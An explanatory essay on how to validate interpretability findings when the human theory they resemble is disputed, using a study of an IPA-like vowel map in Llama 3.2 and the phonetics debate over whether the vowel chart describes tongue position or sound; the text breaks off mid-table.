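# Validating an interpretability finding when the human theory it matches is disputed

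## Checking a model's insides against a human theory

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what goes on inside a trained model. It is needed because developers write the procedure by which a model learns, and that procedure then fills in a huge collection of numbers that nobody chose or annotated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the resulting gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. An *interpretability finding* is a claim about what a trained model represents or computes, based on inspecting or altering its internal states.

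Interpretability findings are hard to check. Researchers often support one by showing that it resembles something people already believe about the subject, such as a grammar, a map or a chart of speech sounds. The *reference theory* is the theory, chart or annotation scheme to which the finding is compared. The comparison is fairly simple when everyone agrees that the reference theory is correct. But many reference theories are simplifications, and specialists dispute some of them, which makes it unclear what a resemblance proves.

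### How a language model processes text

A language model predicts how a text continues. A separate program first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. "Cat" will usually be one token, while a rare word such as "photoperiodism" may be split into several. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, and the model has an *embedding* for each one, a list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. In a small model, the list may contain about two thousand numbers. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's predictions. Nobody enters a word's pronunciation into the list, so if the embeddings of a text-only model reflect how words sound, training has put that information there using only patterns in written text.

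Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, a textbook chapter, describe the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. It consists of a stack of layers. At every position in the text the model keeps a running list of numbers, which starts out as the token's embedding, and each layer adds two contributions to it. One comes from attention and the other from a small network, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP. Leaving out some rescaling, the list h after layer n is

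h(n) = h(n−1) + attention(n) + MLP(n)

Since each layer only adds to the list, the list at any depth is the embedding plus the sum of what the layers so far have added. Researchers can therefore examine what a single component added. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

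The MLP works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and each layer has several units of attention, called *attention heads*, working side by side. From the running list at each position, a head computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that and earlier positions, and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to average the values and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the running list. For example, C would come next in the sequence A B C A B. In a small two-layer transformer, as Barez and colleagues recount, one head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds a trace of the B before it. A head in the next layer uses that trace to get from the second B to C.

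### Four tools for looking inside

A model's *activations* are the numbers it computes during a run. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property off them. To probe for whether a word is a noun, a researcher collects activations h for a few thousand words, labels each word, and fits weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b gives the right label as often as possible. Accuracy on words left out of the fitting indicates whether a weighted sum of the activations can recover the property, but not whether the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses, and that a probe may succeed by detecting something merely correlated with its target, such as word frequency.

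An *intervention* changes a model's internal numbers during a run to see how its output changes. A probe's weights define a direction w in activation space, so a researcher can add a multiple of w and see whether the output shifts towards the property. The researcher can also remove the direction by replacing each activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, which has no component along w. If the model then does much worse at a task, something in that direction mattered to the task, although a clumsy removal can also damage neighbouring information. If nothing changes, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, because the same information may survive elsewhere in the model.

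*Activation patching* is an intervention that replaces some of a model's internal numbers, usually with numbers from another run. For example, a researcher might run one prompt that asks for the capital of France and another that asks for the capital of Italy, then copy the output of one attention head from the Italian run into the French one and let the rest of the computation continue. If that head carried information about the country, the margin by which "Paris" outscores "Rome" will shrink, and the size of the drop measures the head's contribution. Repeating the swap for every head lets the researcher rank them by contribution.

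*Principal component analysis* (PCA) needs no labels and does not alter the model. It takes a cloud of points in a space of many dimensions and finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two or three directions gives a picture. Jeffrey Elman used PCA in 1991 to follow the internal states of a small network as it worked through a sentence word by word. The picture can mislead because, as Barez and colleagues note, the information of interest may not lie where the spread is greatest, and features that overlap inside a model cannot all line up with perpendicular axes. The axes also have no names, so someone has to look at the picture and decide what "left" and "up" stand for.

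### Why researchers turn to human theories

A reference theory supplies those names. With probes, the theory enters even earlier, because it also supplies the training labels. The probing studies that were popular between 2016 and 2019 tested, among other things, whether a layer's activations contained syntactic categories and semantic roles. Those categories come from linguists, so a probe trained on them cannot find one that no linguist has thought of.

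A model's internals are unlabeled, so when researchers have no correct answer to check a finding against, they compare it with a familiar pattern instead. The rough argument is that a few dozen points can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, hardly any of which look like a known chart, so an analysis that produces the known chart has probably found something real. For example, McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, took a partial likeness between the standard vowel chart and the arrangement of vowels in Llama 3.2, a text-only language model, as a sign that the model has an organized representation of vowels.

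This reasoning has some merit, but whether a pattern looks familiar depends on the observer as well as the model. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished in 2020 between the *plausibility* of an interpretation, meaning how convincing people find it, and its *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model does. An interpretation can have either without the other. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the distinction to a pair of networks, one of which puts a model's activations into words while the other rebuilds the activations from those words. The words could be a private code in which each token stands for some direction in the activation space, in which case the rebuilding would succeed but a human reader would learn nothing. An attractive chart can have the opposite fault of convincing people while misdescribing the computation.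 The paper calls for independent checks, meaning checks that could refute the explanation, because passing a check that could not refute it provides no evidence.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that humans and machines have different concepts, which they assume more than they show. They demonstrate that newly coined words can control the length and variety of a model's answers. This is useful, but it does not establish that existing words fail. Barez and colleagues still take the possibility of different concepts seriously in their survey. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information recognisable across contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. If some of a model's concepts have no human name, a search for familiar patterns will miss them. Barez and colleagues also leave open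 whether explanations of a model's mechanisms have an objective ground truth.

### The vowel chart

The International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA) is a set of symbols for transcribing the speech sounds of any language. A group of European language teachers led by Paul Passy proposed the first version in the 1880s. The *IPA vowel chart* is its four-sided diagram of vowels, with *height* running from top to bottom and *backness* from left to right. In the traditional reading the two dimensions describe the tongue: how high it is, and how far back in the mouth its highest point lies. A reader can feel both. Going from "beat" to "bat", the jaw drops and the tongue goes down with it; going from "beat" to "boot", the tongue draws back and, in many dialects, the lips round. eCampusOntario's *Chapter 3*, the phonetics chapter of an open textbook, uses a simplified chart with nine cells, on which five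 common English vowels have these places:

| Word | IPA symbol | Height | Backness |
|---|---|---|---|
| beat | i | high | front |
| bat | æ | low | front |
| but | ʌ | mid | central |
| boot | u | high | back |
| bot | ɑ | low | back |

The outline is a rectangle with its lower left corner missing, because a speaker cannot make a low vowel as far forward as a high one. The jaw is hinged, so it swings backward as it drops and carries the tongue with it.

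The chart has no axis for *lip rounding*, which phoneticians show by their choice of symbol. The vowel in French "tu", written [y], is in nearly the same place on the chart as the [i] in "beat", but the speaker rounds their lips.

Vowels can also be described acoustically. The vocal folds produce a buzz, and its rate sets the pitch of the voice. The throat and mouth act as a filter that strengthens some of the buzz's frequencies. *Formants* are the resonance frequencies of this filter. Phoneticians number them from the lowest up, and the first two, F1 and F2, largely determine how a vowel sounds. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, show the spectrum of the vowel in "had" from a recorded telephone call. The sound wave repeats about 234 times a second, while the spectrum has peaks near 930, 1,860 and 3,020 hertz. Moving the tongue, jaw or lips changes the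 shape of the filter, which moves the peaks.

The two descriptions agree well. Vaissière (2011), in *On the acoustic and perceptual characterization of reference vowels*, states that the lower the vowel, the higher its F1, and the further back the vowel, the lower its F2. A plot with F1 increasing downwards and F2 increasing towards the left therefore looks much like the IPA chart. But for some French speakers, [i] and [y] have similar F1 and F2 values, and the third formant is needed to tell them apart.

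### When the reference is a simplification

An *idealization* is a description that deliberately simplifies or distorts its subject to be useful. A metro map with straight lines and evenly spaced stations is one. The nine-cell vowel chart is another, as eCampusOntario acknowledges. The chart divides the continuum of vowel quality into regions. Lips can be spread, neutral or rounded, but phoneticians usually group spread and neutral together as "unrounded" because languages almost never use the difference. They also judge backness relative to the tongue's range at a given height, so the vowels in "beat" and "bat" both count as front, even though the tongue is typically somewhat further back for "bat".

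A *gold standard* is a reference trusted enough that any disagreement with it counts as an error. Speech research has long used such references. TIMIT, for example, is a collection of 6,300 sentences read aloud by 630 speakers, with a hand-made label for each speech sound. Engineers who test a speech recognizer on TIMIT usually count its output as wrong wherever it differs from these labels. Human judgment can also serve as the gold standard in interpretability. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, reports that Kopf and colleagues had annotators label neurons that respond to several concepts to create the ground truth.

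Treating an idealization as a gold standard can make an accurate model look wrong. Some English speakers pronounce "but" with a back vowel, which the nine-cell chart leaves out. If a model's internal arrangement puts that vowel well to the back, it contradicts the chart but may reflect this pronunciation.

A match can be just as hard to interpret. If the model gives "beat" and "bat" exactly the same degree of frontness, it agrees perfectly with the labels, but here the labels differ from the tongue's actual position. Coarse agreement can also easily happen by chance. Five vowels can fall along an axis in 120 different orders. In 8 of them, the two front vowels are at one end, the two back vowels are at the other, and "but" is in between, if either end may count as the front. A random order therefore has a one in fifteen chance of matching, and a researcher who inspects three independent axes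 has nearly a one in five chance of finding a match by luck. Phoneticians also dispute whether the real chart describes the tongue or the sound, so "matches the chart" can mean two different things.

Validation has to start by separating the finding's claims, since there are usually several and some may not depend on the human theory at all. The researcher then needs to examine that theory, the reference, to establish what it describes and how well. Only then can the researcher decide whether the model should match the reference's groups, order or distances. The next step is to score the model against more than one reference and look closely at the *discriminating cases*, the items on which two rival references make different predictions. Other tests, including interventions, can be done without a reference theory. Finally, the researcher has to weigh the results when no standard deserves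 full trust. Measurement theory, the study of what numbers assigned to things can legitimately mean, has tools for this.

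## Separating the claims: the vowel chart found in Llama 3.2

McLaughlin and colleagues studied Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that Meta trained on text alone. Their most striking result, that the vowels inside the model form a pattern similar to the IPA chart, is the last of four claims. They first read phonemes, the speech sounds that can distinguish words (such as the vowels in "beat" and "bat"), off the model's embeddings. They then used this information to change the model's rhymes, traced it to one attention head, and used that head to map the vowels. The claims rest on different evidence, so someone who rejects the map can still accept the other three.

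Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort evidence on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. The lowest rung is association, where A tends to occur with B. The middle rung is intervention, where changing A changes B. The top rung is the counterfactual, where B would have come out differently on this particular input if A had been different. Joshi and colleagues also put on the top rung any claim that a component is necessary for a behaviour or is the only mechanism behind it. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher rung. A probe finds associations and activation patching shows the effects of interventions, so neither alone can establish that a component is "the" mechanism for anything.

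### Reading phonemes from embeddings

McLaughlin and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of single-token words. The probe predicts whether each word contains each of 44 common English phonemes. For "leet", the correct answer is yes for /l/, /i/ and /t/ and no for the other 41. The correct answers came from WikiPron, a database that Lee, Ashby and colleagues built by collecting pronunciations from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that anyone can edit (*Massively Multilingual Pronunciation Mining with WikiPron*, 2020).

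The probe predicted the correct phonemes for about 96% of the words. When McLaughlin and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to random embeddings, it was correct for 42%. The gap suggests that Llama's embeddings contain information about pronunciation, because random embeddings contain none.

But 42% is a strangely high score for random embeddings. Getting every phoneme right that often would be close to impossible on words the probe had never seen, but it is easy to explain on the words used for fitting. The probe has 2,048 weights for each phoneme, and a classifier with that many weights can memorize any labels on about two thousand randomly placed points. McLaughlin and colleagues don't say whether they scored the probe on words left out of the fitting. Either they didn't, or they counted a word as correct by a looser standard than getting every phoneme right. In both cases the advantage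 over random embeddings is still meaningful, but 96% probably overstates how well the probe would do on a new word.

Systems built to pronounce written words do much worse on unseen entries from the same source. In *Avengers, Ensemble!*, Gautam, Li and colleagues (2021) combined seven such systems and got 37.43% of the test words wrong. The comparison is loose because their systems had to give the phonemes in order and the test set was not limited to words common enough to be single tokens. Still, it would be surprising if a simple probe beat them by more than thirty percentage points on words it had never seen.

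Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, ran a stricter test on six text-only models, including Llama 3.1, a larger relative of the model in the vowel study. They fitted each probe on 80% of their examples, scored it on the remaining 20%, and repeated this ten times. In one task, the probe classified pairs of words as rhyming or not. They kept only rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ, such as "night" and "kite", so that the probe could not succeed by comparing the spelling of the endings. Accuracy at Llama 3.1's best layer was 79.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

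Even this score may make the model look better than it is. Liao and Shi's probe reads only the numbers at the last token of the prompt. At the input layer those numbers depend on that one token, so a probe there cannot compare two words. It still got 72.5% right, which suggests that some other regularity in the word list helped it predict the answers.

In another task, Liao and Shi used the probe to predict a word's phonemes. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. Llama 3.1 scored 0.05 at the input layer and 0.39 at its best layer, while random embeddings scored slightly below 0. The scores are low partly because the probe had to predict arbitrary numbers that Liao and Shi had assigned to the phonemes. They concede that a different kind of probe would suit the task better.

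So the signal is real, but probably a good deal weaker than 96% suggests. It may also partly reflect spelling. Earlier work cited in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) found that embeddings contain information about spelling as well as sound, and a comparison with random embeddings cannot separate the two. The probe shows that the embeddings are associated with the phoneme labels, but not whether Llama uses that information.

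### Changing the rhymes

The probe's weights for a single phoneme form a list of 2,048 numbers, exactly as long as an embedding. McLaughlin and colleagues call this list the *phoneme vector*, and they tested whether adding it to an embedding has the effect that its name suggests. They gave the model a prompt that introduces a few examples of words rhyming with a given word, and changed that word's embedding E to

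E′ = E + c(μ − ξ)

Here ξ is the phoneme vector of the vowel in the word, μ is the vector of another vowel, and c sets the strength of the change. The formula subtracts some of the old vowel and adds the same amount of the new one.

In their example, the word is "leet", ξ corresponds to /i/, as in "beat", and μ corresponds to /ɛ/, as in "bet". When c is near zero, the model outputs words with /i/. As c grows, it tends to switch to words with /ɛ/. Sometimes a third vowel appears in between, which gives a further clue about how the vowels relate.

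This is evidence from the middle rung. It is better evidence than a loss of rhyming ability would be, because the new rhymes have the vowel the researchers chose. A push in a random direction would be much more likely to spoil the rhymes than to turn them all into words like "bet". McLaughlin and colleagues give examples but no overall success rate, so it is hard to know how often the switch works or how strong the push has to be. A large c could move the embedding far from that of any real word.

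The experiment shows that these vectors can control the vowel of the model's rhymes, at least for the words tried, but not that Llama itself computes with them. Joshi and colleagues make this point about this kind of intervention, which researchers call "steering". A direction that works for steering may combine several properties, and other directions may work equally well. For example, replacing /i/ with /ɛ/ in English often means replacing "ee" or "ea" with "e", so the vector could partly be changing the spelling.

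### Finding the head

McLaughlin and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of Llama use the information. They ran the rhyming prompt with pairs of words that don't rhyme with each other. For "clean" the model's top prediction was "keen", and for "track" it was "back". They then patched every attention head and MLP, one at a time, and measured the effect on the margin between "keen" and "back".

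Head 13 in layer 12 had the largest effect, with an average score of 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the whole difference between the two runs. The next highest component scored 0.19, and the average across components was 0.002. At the last position of the prompt, where the model has to produce a rhyme, this head attends to the word that needs rhyming.

McLaughlin and colleagues also looked at what the head adds to the running list. They used the *logit lens*, a technique that converts numbers from the middle of a model into scores for tokens, as if they were the model's final output. The highest-scoring tokens tended to sound like part of the target word, and some were in other scripts. For "plush" they included an Arabic token for the "sh" sound, and for "clean" a Hindi token pronounced "een". Shared letters cannot explain these matches between scripts. McLaughlin and colleagues named the head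 a "phoneme mover head".

They checked this by hand on 100 runs, using words drawn at random from a list of common English words. They called the head's output coherent if at least five of its ten highest-scoring tokens contained phonemes similar to the target rhyme, and counted a run as a success if a correct rhyme was among the model's ten most likely next tokens.

| | Coherent head output | Incoherent head output |
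|---|---|---|
| Model finds a rhyme | 55% | 0% |
| Model finds no rhyme | 25% | 18% |

The four figures add up to 98, so two runs are missing, but the pattern is still clear. If success were unrelated to the head's output, about ten of the 18 runs with incoherent output should have succeeded, but none did. However, McLaughlin and colleagues judged coherence themselves, and the model still failed in 25 of the 80 runs with coherent output.

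The researchers describe coherent output from the phoneme mover head, head 13 in layer 12, as a prerequisite for rhyming in every run they looked at. Another of their experiments is evidence against a causal requirement. Two heads in layer 14 attend to almost exactly the same places as the phoneme mover head. When the researchers set the outputs of all three heads to zero, the model could no longer produce a rhyme as a single token and instead spelled one out, for instance "l" followed by "ush", with mixed results. When they left any one of the three intact, the original rhyming ability returned. So Llama can rhyme without its phoneme mover head, as long as one of the other two is working. A more likely explanation of the table is that Llama has learned the pronunciation of some words better than that of others, and that the well-learned words produce both a coherent head output and a good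 rhyme.

This evidence supports the claim that head 13 in layer 12 carries a good part of the information that decides between two rhymes in prompts of this form. Calling the head "necessary" or "the mechanism" would go too far. McLaughlin and colleagues deserve credit for running and reporting the experiment that shows this.

### Mapping the vowels

To make the map, McLaughlin and colleagues collected the outputs of head 13 for 5,742 words in the rhyming prompt, ran PCA on them, and plotted the probe's phoneme vectors along the resulting axes. The points therefore come from the embeddings, and the axes come from a head twelve layers further up. The rationale is that the outputs of a head that moves information about sound should vary mostly in directions that matter for sound. As a check, they also plotted the head's outputs for 2,000 one-vowel words on the same axes. After some rescaling,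 these outputs clustered around the vectors for the vowels in those words.

Voiced and voiceless consonants in pairs such as /b/ and /p/, which differ in whether the vocal folds vibrate, were consistently arranged along the third axis. For vowels, the first two axes partly reflected both dimensions of the IPA chart, frontness and height. Front vowels tended to have positive values on both axes, central vowels lay around the origin, and back vowels tended to have negative values. Within each group, higher vowels had lower values on the second axis than lower vowels.

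Llama's map does not match the IPA chart everywhere. On the chart, /a/ is a low front vowel, but on the map it sits at the high end of the front vowels. The vowel in "bit", /ɪ/, is further forward on the map than on the chart. McLaughlin and colleagues redrew the IPA chart with the vowels moved to fit the model, and presented it as a partial picture of "Llama's internal vowel model".

The paper treats the IPA chart as a description of the anatomy of the human mouth and points out that Llama has no mouth. It infers that the places where Llama's map departs from the chart reveal a vowel model distinct from the human one. But phoneticians disagree about whether the chart describes anatomy at all, so a departure from the chart may not be a departure from anatomy. The inference also makes the finding hard to refute, because it is difficult to think of a result other than complete disorder that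 would have counted against it. A vowel in its charted position would be taken to support an organized representation, and a vowel anywhere else would be taken to support an organized representation of Llama's own.

PCA provides associations, so the map belongs on the lowest rung. It supports the claim that the phoneme vectors, when plotted on these axes, partly follow the order of the vowels on the IPA chart. McLaughlin and colleagues intervened using the phoneme vectors, and those interventions would work just as well if the vowels had no meaningful arrangement. They did not move a vowel along one of the map's axes to see whether the rhymes became "higher" or "more front".

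### What each claim relies on

| Claim | Rung | Human standard that it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read phonemes from embeddings | association | phoneme labels |
| Phoneme vectors can change the vowel of a rhyme | intervention | phoneme labels |
| One head carries much of the information used for rhyming | intervention | judgments of which words rhyme |
| The vowels are arranged partly as on the IPA chart | association | phoneme labels and the IPA chart |

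Only the last claim depends on the chart. If phoneticians abandoned the chart, the probe would still recover phonemes, "leet" would still lose its vowel, and head 13 would still score 0.48. Neither the dispute over what the chart means nor a good match with it affects how strong those results are.

The phoneme labels matter more widely, and they have problems too. Lee and colleagues found 153 different symbols in a sample of Wiktionary's English entries, and Gautam and colleagues found 124 in a later sample. No variety of English has nearly that many phonemes; the usual count is between 38 and 45. Wiktionary's contributors speak different dialects and transcribe in different amounts of detail. In the data Gautam and colleagues examined, "cot" and "caught" have different vowels, but "aughts" has the vowel of "cot". The /k/ in "kill" is marked as having a puff of air after it, but the /k/ in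 "killer" is not. McLaughlin and colleagues used 44 phonemes, so they must have merged or dropped many of the symbols.

Random errors of this kind should mostly blur the phoneme vectors. They can't account for the gap between 96% and 42%, because both probes used the same labels. A consistent transcription convention is a bigger worry, since it can move a vector in a particular direction. One such convention may explain the oddest points on the map. English has *diphthongs*, vowels that glide from one quality to another, and WikiPron's entries often write them as two symbols. Gautam and colleagues give "cry" as /k ɹ a ɪ/. Many transcriptions of American English use /a/ almost only in diphthongs, because "bat" has /æ/ and "bot" has /ɑ/. A probe trained on such labels to detect /a/ is in effect detecting the vowels of "cry" and "cloud". Many of the words with those vowels are also labelled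 /ɪ/, so the vector for /a/ could easily end up near the high front vowels. The vector for /ɪ/ would mix the vowel of "bit" with the endings of "cry" and "day".

McLaughlin and colleagues also note that these phonemes are often parts of diphthongs, and suspect that the exceptions arise from how the phonemes occur in context. They treat the exceptions as a fact about Llama's vowel model. But if the exceptions come from how the labels divide diphthongs, the map's strangest feature isn't evidence of a non-human vowel model. To test this, someone could label each diphthong as a single unit, fit the probe again, and check whether /ɪ/ moves back to its expected place.

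### How often claims outrun their methods

Two audits from 2026 suggest that interpretability researchers often draw conclusions stronger than their evidence supports. Both audits are position papers arguing for clearer standards, and both have weaknesses that make their exact figures unreliable.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow their standard from econometrics. Economists who claim that one thing causes another are expected to state their *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which their data would establish the claim. Lin and Liu list three for activation patching. The components tested must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a parallel pathway that is normally dormant, and the score must measure the behaviour in question. Because Llama has three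 rhyming heads, anyone who assumed that head 13 accounted for all the pathways would have been wrong, and the patching score alone would not have revealed the mistake.

For their first audit, Lin and Liu chose ten papers that use a range of methods, and a single coder assessed each one. Six papers discussed some of their identification assumptions, but none had a section devoted to them or a test that could have refuted them. In five papers, the researchers used a measure of success, such as the size of a patching effect, to support a causal claim without stating what else would have to be true. The researchers in three other papers did so in part.

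In the follow-up, two coders assessed 30 papers. Again, no paper had a section dedicated to its assumptions, and between 19 and 26 substituted a measure of success for them, depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements between the coders. But the coders had only each paper's title, abstract, type of method, venue and year. An abstract is unlikely to show whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so finding none in these 30 papers adds little to the earlier finding of none in ten. The coders also agreed poorly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it made the substitution. Lin and Liu acknowledge that their samples can't show how widespread the problem is.

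Joshi and colleagues measured a problem closer to the one with the vowel map. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers and rated each claim's method and wording separately on Pearl's ladder. "Correlates with" belongs on the lowest rung, "causally affects" on the middle one, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" on the top. A claim has a gap if its wording is on a higher rung than its method.

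Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had a gap (confidence interval 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung in 76 claims, typically because a paper described a patching result as if it had revealed the whole mechanism. It was two rungs in 23 claims, for example when researchers fitted a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" a property. The rate was about the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

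A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding, while humans wrote the definitions and checked 43 of the claims. Joshi and colleagues then had seven models repeat the classification from fixed instructions. Agreement on the wording was 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance. In that repetition, Claude Opus 4.5 classified only 41.9% of the claims as having a gap. When Joshi and colleagues excused claims whose gap came only from a conventional verb or the word "the", the original rate fell to 47%.

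The treatment of "encodes" is a deeper problem, because many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can recover something. The coding rules put it on the top rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues provide for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim that needs only association. If the coding followed the checklist, a good share of the two-rung gaps might disappear. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing their rate as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy, and say it measures how easily a reader could take the wording too strongly.

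In the Llama study, McLaughlin and colleagues write that the pattern of the vowel vectors "suggests the use of an internal vowel model". Under the same rules, hedges such as "suggests" don't count, and statements about what a model uses belong on the top rung. PCA is on the lowest, so the claim would be two rungs above its evidence. The researchers could close the gap by describing the map as a partial resemblance between two arrangements, or by intervening along its axes to see whether the rhymes change as the chart predicts.

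## Examining the reference: does the vowel chart describe the tongue or the sound?

Calling an oddly placed vowel in Llama "non-human" assumes that the IPA chart shows what humans do. Whether it does depends on whether a position on the chart stands for a position of the tongue (the *articulatory reading*) or a quality of sound, which phoneticians can measure through the formants (the *acoustic reading*). A researcher can check any reference theory by looking at how its makers arrived at it and then at whether later measurements support it, and the vowel chart has problems in both respects.

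### How the vowels got their places

Until the middle of the nineteenth century, scholars described vowels by the jaw, the lips and three movements of the tongue: towards the throat, towards the hard palate at the front of the roof of the mouth, or towards the soft palate behind it. Wood (1975), in *The Weaknesses of the Tongue-Arching Model of Vowel Articulation*, recounts how a grid replaced this scheme. The tongue forms a hump in the mouth, and in 1867 the phonetician Alexander Melville Bell classified each vowel by how high and how far forward the hump is. While working on one troublesome English vowel, Bell decided that the hump could also rise halfway between front and back, so he added a column of central vowels. The grid had cells for sounds that nobody had described yet, which appealed to linguists and missionaries who kept encountering unfamiliar vowels.

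Bell could not see the tongue during speech, since X-rays came three decades later, so he had to go by how the muscles felt. Wood explains in *The History of the Classical Vowel Articulation Model* (1987) that the grid also rested on a mistaken theory of sound. Bell thought the hump of the tongue closes off a cavity at the front of the mouth, and that the size and shape of this cavity give each vowel a single characteristic resonance. The throat also shapes the formants, but the grid leaves it out.

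Daniel Jones, a British phonetician, introduced the *cardinal vowels* in 1917. Phoneticians can describe a vowel of any language by saying which of these eight reference sounds it lies between. According to Vaissière, Jones defined three of them by the position of the tongue, which is as high and as far forward as possible for [i], as high and as far back as possible for [u], and as low and as far back as possible for [ɑ]. He placed the other five by ear so that the steps between neighbours sounded equal, with [e], [ɛ] and [a] between [i] and [ɑ], and [ɔ] and [o] between [ɑ] and [u]. Strycharczuk, Kirkham and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensionality Reduction in Lingual Articulation of Vowels*, count [a] among the vowels that Jones defined by the tongue, so specialists disagree on how many fixed points the scheme has.

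Jones then assumed that equal steps in sound were also equal steps of the tongue. In *The vowel space* (English Speech Services), Geoff Lindsey repeats a story about this from Peter Ladefoged, a younger phonetician. Jones had X-ray photographs of all eight of his own cardinal vowels but published only four. When Ladefoged asked why, Jones smiled and said, "People would have found them too confusing."

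The International Phonetic Association adopted Jones's scheme. Its 1999 Handbook still derives the chart's outline from the position of the tongue's highest point in four extreme vowels. It adds that phoneticians space the vowels in between by ear, and that partly for this reason the chart is "an abstraction and not a direct mapping of tongue position".

The English Speech Services essay points out that rounding the lips changes a vowel's sound, so a diagram of sound would have to put [i] and [y] in clearly different places. The chart puts them almost on top of each other, as a diagram of the tongue should. But Jones set the distance from [i] to [e] by ear, so neither reading fits the whole chart.

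### The case for sound

Early evidence that the vowel chart may not describe tongue height came in 1910, when E. A. Meyer hung thin strips of metal foil from a false palate so that the tongue bent them into its own shape. The chart places [ɪ], the vowel in "bit", above [e], which is close to the vowel in "bait", but German, Dutch and Swedish speakers held the tongue lower for [ɪ].

George Oscar Russell, an American speech scientist, took several thousand X-rays of more than 400 people. He wanted to show students the tongue positions they knew from textbooks, but couldn't get a convincing enough set. In 1928 he concluded that phoneticians were thinking about sound and using "physiological fantasy" to express it. Fischer-Jørgensen (1984), in *Some Basic Vowel Features*, suspects that Russell's aggressive tone is why the work had little influence.

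Ladefoged, De Clerk and Harshman made X-ray films of six speakers for *Control of the Tongue in Vowels* (1971). Each speaker said ten sentences of the form "say heed again", with a different vowel each time. Expert judges thought that all six had the same accent, but their tongues moved differently. Three of them got from "hid" to "head" to "had" by lowering the jaw, which carried the tongue down with it. The other three also moved the tongue relative to the jaw, each to a different degree. Some speakers bunched up the tongue for "heed" and "hayed" and flattened it for the other front vowels, while one used the same shape for all the front vowels. The only fairly consistent pattern across the six was that the front of the tongue rose as the root moved forward.

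Ladefoged and colleagues proposed keeping the traditional terms but changing their meaning. "Height" would be the inverse of F1, and "fronting" would be the distance between F1 and a weighted average of the higher formants. They thought lip rounding might be the only vowel feature that truly describes a movement.

Wood wanted to know how common the anomalies were, and collected 38 sets of X-ray tracings that other researchers had published for 15 languages. Few sets contained every vowel, so each comparison uses only some of them:

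| Higher on the chart | Lower on the chart | Tongue height in the X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| [ɪ], "bit" | [e], "bait" | lower for [ɪ] in all 7 English and German sets |
| [ʊ], "put" | [o], "boat" | higher for [ʊ] in 3 sets, the same in 1, lower in 3 |
| [ɔ], "bought" | [ɑ] or [a], "bot" | higher for [ɔ] in about a third of 22 sets |
| [o], "boat" | [ɑ] or [a], "bot" | higher for [o] in about two thirds of the sets |

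Phoneticians could fix a consistent error, like the one with "bit" and "bait", by swapping the two vowels on the chart. That won't work for the other pairs, because their order changes from one speaker to the next.

Ladefoged later compared the early phoneticians to astronomers before Galileo, who could predict the movements of the planets fairly well while believing that everything went round the earth. The phoneticians thought they were describing the highest point of the tongue, he wrote, but "They were actually describing formant frequencies." X-rays can show that the tongue doesn't follow the chart, but measurements of the formants are also needed to show that the sound does. In their 1971 paper, Ladefoged and colleagues relied on the judges' ears and reported no formant values for the six speakers.

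In 1948 Martin Joos compared Jones's chart with a plot of tongue positions from X-rays and a plot of the formants of French vowels, and found that it looked more like the formant plot. Fischer-Jørgensen gave this resemblance little weight because Jones had spaced most of the cardinal vowels by ear. Her objection is fair when applied to Bell's original grid, but today's chart inherited Jones's spacing, so for anyone using that chart her point lends some support to the acoustic reading.

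### The case for the tongue

Fischer-Jørgensen, a Danish phonetician, wrote the fullest defence of the articulatory reading, building on work by J. C. Catford. She pointed out that many X-rays agree quite well with the traditional descriptions, and that one of the critics' favourite counterexamples was a poor one. It came from X-rays of Daniel Jones's colleague Stephen Jones, who spoke with one metal chain along his tongue and another running through his nose and down behind the soft palate. She had also heard that he had all the teeth on one side removed to get clearer pictures. His vowels were probably unnatural under these conditions. But this doesn't refute the wider evidence. Wood notes that researchers who used newer X-ray films, with very short exposures and no chains, found the same reversal of "bit" and "bait".

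Her answer to that reversal is more interesting. Phoneticians call the vowels in "beat" and "bait" *tense* and those in "bit" and "bet" *lax*; in English, lax vowels need a consonant after them. Jones treated the difference as one of height and backness, and described [ɪ] as a lowered and retracted [i]. Many German, Dutch and Scandinavian phoneticians treated it as a dimension of its own. Wood's X-rays suggest that they were right, because the jaw and the tongue do different jobs:

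| | Tongue bunched (tense) | Tongue flatter (lax) |
|---|---|---|
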